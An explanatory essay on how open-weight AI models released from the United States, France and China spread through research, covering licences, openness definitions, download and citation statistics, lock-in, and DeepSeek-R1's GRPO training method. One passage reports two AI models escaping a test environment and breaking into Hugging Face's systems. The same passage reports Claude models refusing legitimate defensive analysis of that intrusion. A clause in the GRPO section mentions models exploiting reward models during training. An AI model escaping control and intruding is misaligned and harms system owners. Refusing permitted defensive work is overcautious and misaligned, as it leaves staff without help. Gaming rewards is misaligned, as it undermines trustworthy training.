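# How open-weight AI models and tools released from one country shape research worldwide, and who is responsible for the consequences

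## Open weights, research tools and the countries they come from

An open-weight AI model is one whose developers publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download. Researchers in universities, companies and government laboratories build on these models and on free software for training and testing them. A few developers supply most of the models and software, and the leading ones have tended to be in one country at a time, first the United States, then briefly France for language models, and China since 2025. A team's decision in California or Hangzhou about what to publish can therefore affect what a doctoral student in Nairobi is able to study.

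### What is in the file

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the weights are the constants in that calculation. They start out random. Training software compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight to make the prediction slightly better, and repeats this over trillions of tokens, after which the weights are fixed. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the software developer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which is about four and a half bits per weight.

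Training a model takes far more computing than running it, which largely explains why researchers build on other people's models. Meta, which owns Facebook, published figures for its Llama 4 Scout model alongside the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). Training the model took 5 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 processors. The finished weights, once compressed, fit on a single H100, so anyone who downloads them needs only one processor to use the model.

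Some releases are harder to run. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory takes about twenty H100 GPUs, which usually have 80 gigabytes each. Many researchers who use the largest open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, which in daily use is much like using a closed service.

### What a download permits

With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, users send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company decides which version answers, which requests it turns away and when it retires the model. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, ran into this in July 2026. Two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into its systems, and its staff wanted AI help in working out how. In the account that Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives, Claude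 Opus and Claude Fable refused much of the work, because their safeguards treated the analysis of an attack like an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a compressed version from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and it helped them reconstruct the intrusion. (An attacker has the same freedom to switch, which is where the safety debate starts.)

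Besides running the model on their own terms, researchers who have the file can inspect it by reading the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and changing some of them to see what happens to the output. They can train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. They can archive it, so that another team can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They can also redistribute it where the licence permits.

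In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, a study of the models scientists report using, Dunivin (2026) counts preservation and protection from a provider's unilateral changes among the real benefits of open weights. But Dunivin also warns against mistaking open weights for open science. Although researchers can inspect every weight, it remains extremely hard to tell from the weights why a model behaves as it does.

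### Open-weight and fully open

Weights are the end product of training, and most developers disclose little about what went into them. In its 2024 Open Source AI Definition, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle how much a developer must disclose. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must publish the parameters (weights and other settings), the full code for preparing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

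Few well-known models meet this standard. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition on existing models passed Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle), Google's T5, and two models from the LLM360 project. They failed Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Grok, and Mixtral (from the French company Mistral).

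*AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, by the security specialist Schneier, calls the definition "terrible" because it requires only information about the training data, not the data itself. On this view, the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows secret data defeats itself. The Initiative answers that hospitals cannot publish patient records, that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. That is probably right for an engineer adapting a model. But a researcher who suspects that a model was trained on the test questions needs the data to check, so Schneier's objection is the stronger argument for research.

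The G7 digital ministers (2026) avoided the dispute in May 2026 by naming four grades of openness. They listed no models, so the examples below are ones that fit their criteria.

| Grade | What the developer publishes | Licence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training, all training data | Open source | OLMo |
| Open Source AI | The same, with a description of any data that law or technology makes impossible to share | Open source | A medical model trained on patient records |
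| Open Weights AI | Weights and code for running the model | Open source | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and code for running the model | Restricts some uses or users | Llama 4 |

A fully open model, with its weights, training data and training code all released, belongs in the top row. "Open-weight" commonly covers any model with downloadable weights, but in practice mostly refers to models in the bottom two rows. Developers use these terms more loosely. When the Hangzhou company DeepSeek (2025) announced its reasoning model R1, it called the model "fully open-source", yet the OSAI Index, a European catalogue of model openness, lists nothing about its original training data beyond a claimed size of 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed training data fell from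 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Permissive and restrictive licences

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short software license that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also said that people could train other models on R1's outputs.

Meta's agreement for Llama 4 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in Llama 2 as a move to lock out rivals. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to improve another model, and then distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama". If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and the user must then delete the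 files, so the right to keep an archive copy depends on following the terms.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withheld the rights to the company's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 are multimodal, so a researcher living in Paris could use a product that someone else had built on them but had no licence to work on the weights directly.

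Some American developers license their models more freely than some Chinese ones. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in 2025 under the permissive Apache licence. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require any company with yearly revenue above $20 million to negotiate before selling access to the model as a cloud service. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because nearly every company that sells such access exceeds it.

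### Base models, derivatives, distillation and tools

A base model is a published model that other people train further for their own purposes, and the result is called a derivative. Alibaba's Qwen, a family of models in many sizes, is the base of SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages released in Singapore in late 2025. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, tells that story with some pride in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Nvidia's compressed GLM-5.2 is also a derivative, although Nvidia changed only the precision of its numbers.

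Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek had R1 write many worked answers, then trained six smaller existing models to imitate them. The largest of the six was one of Meta's Llama models.

Research tools are the software, data and tests that researchers build on. One example is vLLM, a free program for running language models efficiently. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report that vLLM's memory management lets the same hardware serve two to four times as much text with a similar delay. Tools attract less attention than models, but a laboratory may keep using the same tool long after replacing the model.

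### What "from one country" means

The largest distilled R1 model has a Chinese teacher, an American base and a Chinese publisher. Anyone who counts models by country has to decide how to classify such cases, and Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit either the adapted model or its base.

A model is usually assigned to the country where the organisation that publishes it has its headquarters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, follows this rule but calls it "an imperfect proxy" because it does not capture the nationality of the people who did the work. Sources can also disagree about where an organisation is based. *The ATOM Report* places Hugging Face in Europe, while Brookings lists it among American start-ups and *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency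 Xinhua, calls it New York-based. *The ATOM Report* also lists AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States. A European who accepts the Llama 4 licence has a contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary under Californian law.

It is easy to assign Alibaba and Google to a country because nobody disputes where their headquarters are. But individuals without a known affiliation and international online groups account for about half of all the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted, and these downloads can't be assigned to a country. The OECD's *AI openness* treats developers separately from the cloud companies that host their models. The United States, China and France lead in developing open-weight models, while hosts in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore offer the most of them.

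A company's headquarters in Beijing or California does not show that a government ordered it to release a model. Chinese policy does favour openness, and Jin and colleagues trace that support through successive Five-Year Plans. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the state's role as substantial but "not the sole determinant" of the models' success. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, kept its best models closed for years under the same government before changing its policy, which is hard to explain if the government simply dictated releases. The American government also supports open models, for example through the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative.

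### From TensorFlow to Kimi

American companies released the first open tools and models that researchers used by default. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists among the early open resources the programming frameworks TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, from Facebook, along with Google's language model BERT. Hugging Face began sharing models in 2019 with PyTorch versions of BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. Meta released the first Llama for research only in February 2023, then Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially, in July. The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B and Mixtral that autumn and winter and led in open language models for some months, until Llama 3 put the United States back in the lead in 2024. Chinese laboratories were also developing models during this period, many of them at first building on Llama, according to Stanford HAI. Alibaba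 released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 that April. By then, researchers in many countries were starting their projects from Chinese models. OpenAI returned to open weights with GPT-OSS in August 2025. In November 2026 the newest large release was again Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world.

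The lead in open-weight models has changed hands several times in under four years, so any account of its consequences has to apply to Meta and Mistral as well as Alibaba. How does a release in one country change what researchers elsewhere do? What duties does that influence create, and for whom? Which developers, hosts, researchers and governments have acted on those duties so far?

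## How much research uses one country's models

Research papers are the best evidence of which models researchers use, because authors normally have to name them. Dunivin searched 21.3 million full-text scientific articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model. In the first half of 2026, about 27% of the papers that used a single model family used a Chinese open-weight family. China leads in open-weight models, but at least 65% of these papers used an American family, most often OpenAI's closed GPT models.

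### Telling use from mention

A search for model names returns many papers unrelated to language models. Papers on solar energy contain the name of SOLAR, a model from the Korean company Upstage, and the word "falcon", also a model name, usually refers to the bird. Other papers mention ChatGPT in passing, describe someone else's experiment with it, or disclose that the authors used it to correct their grammar.

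Dunivin removed these papers in stages. OpenAI's coding agent Codex compiled a first list of model names, which Dunivin checked and extended to 98 families. The names appeared in 339,787 papers. For ambiguous names, Dunivin trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to classify whether a passage was about the AI model, which left 220,844 papers. A second version of SciBERT separated passages in which the authors ran, trained or tested the model from passages that only discussed it, which left 178,531 papers. A third removed statements about AI help with writing, coding or literature searches. Dunivin then dropped papers from before 2023 and papers with no usable date.

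To train the classifier that detects whether researchers used a model, Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand and checked that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave similar labels. DeepSeek then labelled 1,500 passages, which Dunivin used to train SciBERT. Dunivin also hid the model's name in each passage, so that SciBERT could not learn to label a passage as use just because it mentioned ChatGPT.

On passages outside its training set, SciBERT matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. That is decent, but a paper counts as using a model family if SciBERT labels even one of its passages as use. A paper that discusses Qwen at length without using it therefore has many chances to be miscounted, which probably inflates the figures for papers that cover several families.

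### Qwen up, Llama and Mistral down

About 40% of the papers used models from only one family. Dunivin treats these papers as clearer evidence of what researchers prefer, because they had to choose one. Papers that use several families are often comparisons, which tend to include whatever models readers expect.

| Model family | Developer's country | Single-family papers, 2026 | Multi-family papers, 2026 |
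|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | United States | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | United States | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (closed) | United States | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (closed) | United States | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | United States | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | United States | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | China | 0.1% | 4.8% |

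GPT's share of single-family papers has nearly halved from 80.9% in 2023. Llama's share of these papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025. In multi-family papers, Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, and Mistral fell from 20.6% to 12.1%. Researchers were using the best-known Western open models less while they used Qwen more, so general enthusiasm for open weights does not explain Qwen's rise.

The 62.1% for Qwen means that most comparisons now include it, which is a weaker claim than saying that most experiments run on it. Papers that used more than one model family in 2026 used three or four on average, and Qwen accounts for 17.6% of all those uses.

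Papers also appear well after the experiments they describe, so many of the 2026 papers reflect choices researchers made in 2025. Dunivin therefore expects GPT-OSS and the newer Kimi models to become more common in later papers. The sample also leans heavily towards computer science, which accounts for 56% of the single-family papers and 71% of the others. Chemistry accounts for about 0.1% of each, so these figures provide almost no evidence about what chemists do.

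### Inside and outside China

Dunivin also compared model use by where authors work, using 48,129 single-family papers with a known country for the first or last author's institution. Chinese institutions publish more in some fields than in others, so Dunivin estimated what each group would choose if all had the same mix of subfields. For mid-2026, the estimated share using a Chinese open-weight model is 37.1% among papers with a Chinese affiliation and 9.2% among papers with no observed link to China. In 2023 the shares were 2.2% and 0.3%.

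Researchers in China chose open models from other countries in 15.0% of papers, slightly less than the 18.5% among papers with no link to China, so they do not seem to favour openness as such. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) described a similar home preference in its own data, where people typically use models and datasets from their own region most.

Among researchers with no link to China, the share rose thirtyfold in three years, to 9.2%. More than nine in ten of their single-family papers still relied on other models.

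The comparison's weak point is its country data. OpenAlex, the public catalogue of research that Dunivin used, listed a country for only 8.9% of the 2026 single-family papers that used Qwen. Dunivin then looked up the authors' profiles, which raised the figure to 39.5%. The comparison therefore includes roughly 1,400 of these 3,544 papers and omits about 2,100. For single-family papers across all years and models, coverage is 77.1%.

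The papers missing a country are not a random sample either. Open-weight models account for 44.0% of all single-family papers in 2026, but only 35.8% of those with a known country. The shortfall affects authors with and without Chinese names, so both 37.1% and 9.2% are probably too low. Nobody has established where the missing authors work, so it is unclear how much the gap between the two figures would change if they were included.

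Dunivin repeated the analysis with authors' last known institutions and got almost the same result. This is a weak check because that method recovered virtually none of the missing 2026 Qwen papers. The gap is probably real, because Hugging Face has seen the same pattern in a different kind of data, but its size in 2026 is a rough estimate.

### Downloads and derivatives

Download counts are more recent than papers and cover people who never publish. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million and European models had 163 million.

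Although DeepSeek is better known abroad, Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than half the 476 million for Meta's Llama alone. Without Alibaba, China would be well behind the United States on this measure.

Qwen's lead comes largely from small models. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

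Derivatives are closer to research than downloads are, because making one requires work on the model. Lambert and Brand identified them by the label where uploaders name the base model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format.

The three phases of leadership are very clear in this data. Europe, which here means Mistral almost entirely, had 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Meta alone had 44% that August, after the release of Llama 3.1. By February 2026, China had 70% and Europe 4%, and Qwen accounted for nearly all of the Chinese share. (The filter is not perfect. Qwen already seemed to have become the top base model in June 2024, but that spike was mostly spam.)

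Lambert and Brand also used figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter for their own study because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Their objection seems right for measuring research use. Xiaomi's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic rose from zero to 27.2% within about a month of the release of one model, with no similar jump in Hugging Face downloads.

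### Where American models do best

Total downloads favour small models and old ones. A model that runs on a laptop will always get more downloads than one that needs a rack of processors, and a model from 2023 has had years to collect them. Lambert and Brand therefore designed a relative adoption metric, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

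Here D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release. C₁₀ is the number that the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class, b, had at that age. A score of 1 means the new model has as many downloads as the tenth-placed one had at the same age.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 19.4 after two weeks and was still at 11.0 after 60 days. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model in the same size class, with 122 billion weights, scored 7.3 after a month. Two prominent Chinese models in the largest class, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7, stayed below 1 throughout. But GLM-5, Z.ai's successor to GLM 4.7, reached 20.2 after a month, so Chinese developers can get very high scores too.

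The American scores partly reflect weak competition. In May 2026 GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads, while the second most downloaded model in its size class, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million and the tenth had 3.5 million. The metric still shows that developers will quickly adopt a good American model, so American models can compete with Qwen. This has not yet made much difference in the research literature, where GPT-OSS appears in 0.7% of single-family papers.

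### China's share: 17%, 41% or 44%

Journalists and policy analysts often quote a single figure for China's share of open-model downloads, but the figures vary widely. Longpre and colleagues put the share at 17.1%. Hugging Face's spring report put it at 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds the period that figure covers and the American share. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44.2%, from a table that Longpre's own project published.

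| Source | China | United States | Which downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025, only models created in that period, at most one download per user per model per day |
| Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% | 2025, only within a year of each model's creation |

Much of the difference comes from uploads that can't be assigned to a country. In the first row, unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8% of downloads and international online groups for another 23.8%, which leaves 42.4% for all countries combined. Excluding those two groups raises China's share from 17.1% to 40% and America's from 15.8% to 37%, almost exactly the figures in the second row. Hugging Face does not explain in its text how it treated such uploads, and the periods differ by six months, so the match may be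 a coincidence.

Many of the downloads not assigned to a country are of repackaged models. One online group, lmstudio-community, converts other developers' models to run in a popular desktop program, and it had 16.4% of downloads in the first row. A Qwen model downloaded from this group counts as the group's download, not Alibaba's. So the figures of 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States both understate how much people use models trained by those countries' companies.

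The third row is less precise because it comes from Longpre and colleagues' public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's published download counts, and those include repeat downloads. The dashboard's 2.7 billion downloads for China imply about 6.1 billion in total for one year. When Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to remove repeats, they counted 2.2 billion downloads over more than five years. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) took their figure for China, "over 45%", from the same dashboard.

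Lambert and Brand's figure, 56%, differs from the others because their totals include only well-known language models from three regions and exclude image generators, speech models and unaffiliated uploaders.

China leads the United States on every count. But its lead is about one percentage point on the strictest count and about 21 on the loosest, so a figure for China's share means little without its definition.

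### Why downloads are not users

A model's download count can differ greatly from how much people use it, because a person can use a model for a year after one download, and a program can download it thousands of times without anyone using it. Hugging Face counts a download when software requests certain files from its servers. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that this includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without transferring the file.

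Automatic testing is a large source of such requests. Whenever programmers change vLLM's code, automated tests fetch OPT-125M, a small and outdated model, to check that the software still works. Longpre and colleagues give this as their reason for ignoring downloads of any model more than a year old. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also add to the traffic, and Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of requests from them.

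Download counts can also understate use. A university that keeps a copy of Llama on its own cluster may download it once for hundreds of users, and cloud companies store copies in the same way. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, so they probably miss more use in China than elsewhere.

The list of most downloaded models is a poor guide to current research. In an extreme case from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months (The AI Wire, *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026). That is more than Lambert and Brand counted for all language models from China in over two years. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

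A small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, gives the August figures: 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face had 99.2% of the downloads, and 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. The spring report attributed half of all downloads to 200 models. This appears to be a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues attribute the same 49.6% to 2,875 models, which are all those that reached the weekly top 200 at some point in five years.

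Download figures from company announcements can also be hard to compare. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion for Qwen with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Google and Meta figures come from Hugging Face and cover only 2026, while Alibaba's covers all platforms, as China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, points out. Rai says the 3 billion downloads accumulated in six months, whereas CCPIT describes the figure as a cumulative total. Qwen very likely leads both companies, but these three figures don't show by how much.

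Derivative counts are harder to inflate by accident, and they have kept rising. Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. By August there were 151,448. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, says that this was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models and that about 200 more were appearing every day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report, puts the number above 170,000 at the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a derivative, since Hugging Face's March figure rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag.

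Even a derivative is not necessarily research. The AI Wire reports that 28,531 Qwen uploads are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. These copies help people use Qwen, but their makers have not trained anything or tested an idea.

The same caution applies to one of the summer report's more surprising findings. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were built on Chinese ones. The two most prolific American publishers were Nvidia and AMD, which mostly adapt models to demonstrate their own chips. American engineers clearly use Chinese models routinely, but these releases don't show how many American scientists do. Dunivin's 9.2% is still the closest available estimate, though many authors are missing from its data.

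## How a release changes what researchers work on

A new open-weight model first makes some experiments affordable. A few teams publish results with it, later teams use the same model so that readers can compare the results, and programmers tune their software to it. Researchers who would prefer a different model then have to adapt code and rerun older experiments to switch, and many don't bother.

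Few papers explain why their authors chose a model, so the evidence for some of these steps is weak. It is strongest for the first step, because memory and budgets set limits that are easy to calculate.

### What fits on four GPUs

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

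Running a model at the usual precision takes two bytes of memory per weight. Training all its weights with the most common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages.

| Weights | Memory to run | Memory to train | 80-gigabyte GPUs to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 128 GB | 2 |
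| 32 billion | 64 GB | 512 GB | 7 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |

These are minimums, because the text that passes through the model also takes up memory. A team with four 80-gigabyte GPUs can fully train an 8-billion-weight model but not a 32-billion one. (Methods that train only a small set of added weights stretch this a good deal.)

Published research mostly follows this arithmetic. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Models with 7 billion weights appear in 12,198 papers and models with 8 billion in 8,826, against 2,109 for 32 billion. Models with 70 billion weights appear in 4,605 papers, more than the table would suggest, perhaps because many researchers run them without training them.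 Papers at leading conferences report more GPUs than they used to, but *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that very few used 33 or more.

Even small models don't reach everyone. Dong and colleagues compared countries and found that where open-weight models' share of papers was 10 percentage points higher, income per person was 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because running a freely downloaded model still requires a GPU.

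By choosing which model sizes to publish, developers also decide which experiments a university can run. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success to its licence and its range of sizes, which started at 8 billion weights. The smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion, so training all its weights would take at least 22 GPUs. That requirement is probably one reason Llama has become less popular in research.

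The effect also appears within single projects. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a study of two language models that exchange internal signals, includes tests of 889 configurations, all using models with under a billion weights. Each test ran on one GPU for about 17 hours. With Qwen3-4B, each run needed eight GPUs, and the researchers did 27, so they could check their design thoroughly only at the smallest sizes.

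EleutherAI trained all its Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, so researchers can study how learning changes with model size while the data stays the same. Qwen and Llama don't offer that control. Pythia dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) still used six of its models.

### Llama as the default

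*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (March 2026) examined how well language models sort medical papers. The researchers said they chose Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B because these were among the most commonly used downloadable models. They used mostly small versions because they had little computing power. Llama 3.1 was already 20 months old when the study came out, but researchers were still adopting it because it was popular.

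Some defaults last longer than that. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, published in October 2026, tests Llama 2, from 2023, alongside newer models. One of the newer models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also uses Meta's Llama design.

Llama has also changed what people outside computer science can try. In a competition to predict who would have a child, one team turned Dutch population records into written life stories and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Researchers can't normally send such records to an outside company, so the team needed a model it could run inside a secure computing centre. According to *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), GPU time there was limited to about 1,200 hours on four-GPU machines, and the centre's constraints affected the methods teams chose.

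Dong and colleagues found Meta's models in 15,126 papers since 2018 and Alibaba's open-weight models in 8,788. Meta's total is higher, even though Qwen now leads, because Llama had a long head start.

Researchers need old models to compare their results with earlier work, but reviewers often want newer ones. Dong and colleagues warn that reviewers who expect the newest models can block otherwise sound work. Researchers can satisfy both demands by testing more models, though this is harder for a team with four GPUs than for a company. The papers with open-weight models use 4.6 models on average.

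### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how early choices can determine later ones, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in a well-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

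Suppose A and B are model families with n_A and n_B adopters so far. Each adopter adds 0.1 points to their family's value through shared code, published results and colleagues who can help.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who prefer A | 12 + 0.1 n_A | 10 + 0.1 n_B |
| Researchers who prefer B | 10 + 0.1 n_A | 12 + 0.1 n_B |

A researcher who prefers B will still choose A if 10 + 0.1 n_A is greater than 12 + 0.1 n_B, which means that

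n_A − n_B > 2 / 0.1 = 20

Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. The same is true of B. Until then, the lead goes up and down like a running count of heads minus tails in coin tosses. With these numbers, one family wins permanently after a little over 400 choices on average. A family that is 10 ahead has roughly a three in four chance of winning, although neither is better overall.

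After that point, small improvements to B come too late. If A leads by 40, researchers who prefer B still gain 2 points by choosing A, so making B 1 point better doesn't change anyone's decision. Arthur concluded that a technology's dominance is poor evidence of its quality, since the order in which people happened to choose may explain that dominance just as well.

Arthur's account fits open-weight models only in part. He assumed that both technologies are open to everyone and that no owner manipulates their price, which fits free weights better than closed models. But he also assumed that adopters keep their choice for good, whereas a researcher can choose again for every project. He assumed, too, that the benefit of each extra adopter never shrinks, and noted that if it levels off, both technologies can survive.

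Lock-in to a model family seems real but weak. It has tended to last a year or two, and the leading family has changed from Mistral to Llama to Qwen. In an adoption model like Arthur's, a newcomer can win if it is good enough. If each earlier adopter adds a bonus of 0.1 points, a newcomer competing with a family that has 100 more adopters must be more than 10 points better to attract a researcher with no prior preference. Lambert and Brand think that even a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who use open models tend to pick the best one. If so, the bonus for each earlier adopter must be small. Methods and software may be harder to replace than model families.

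### DeepSeek-R1 and GRPO

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a release that changed the methods researchers study. It became known for its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes an answer, a scoring system gives it a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For chatbots, the reward had usually come from a second neural network that developers trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests.

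DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. The company's researchers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they started from the base model V3, gave it no worked examples of reasoning, and rewarded correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers avoided neural reward models for this stage because a model in training can learn to exploit them, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing.

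DeepSeek had introduced the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of the standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that uses less memory. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. For an 8-billion-weight model, that would take roughly another 128 gigabytes of memory. GRPO avoids the second model by having the first one answer each question several times and comparing the answers.

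For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Say the model answers a question four times and the checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. (PyTorch's default formula for the standard deviation divides by three here instead of four, which gives ±0.87.)

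| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | No signal | – |

The only right answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced more strongly than either of two right answers to an easier one. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

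The training software then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

J = average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current model, divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common value, a right answer with an advantage of +1 stops raising the objective once it has become 1.2 times as likely. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 stops raising it once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of what it was. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. DeepSeek set ε far higher, at 10, in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, so the limit applied only to answers that had become more than 11 times as likely. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy,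 and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

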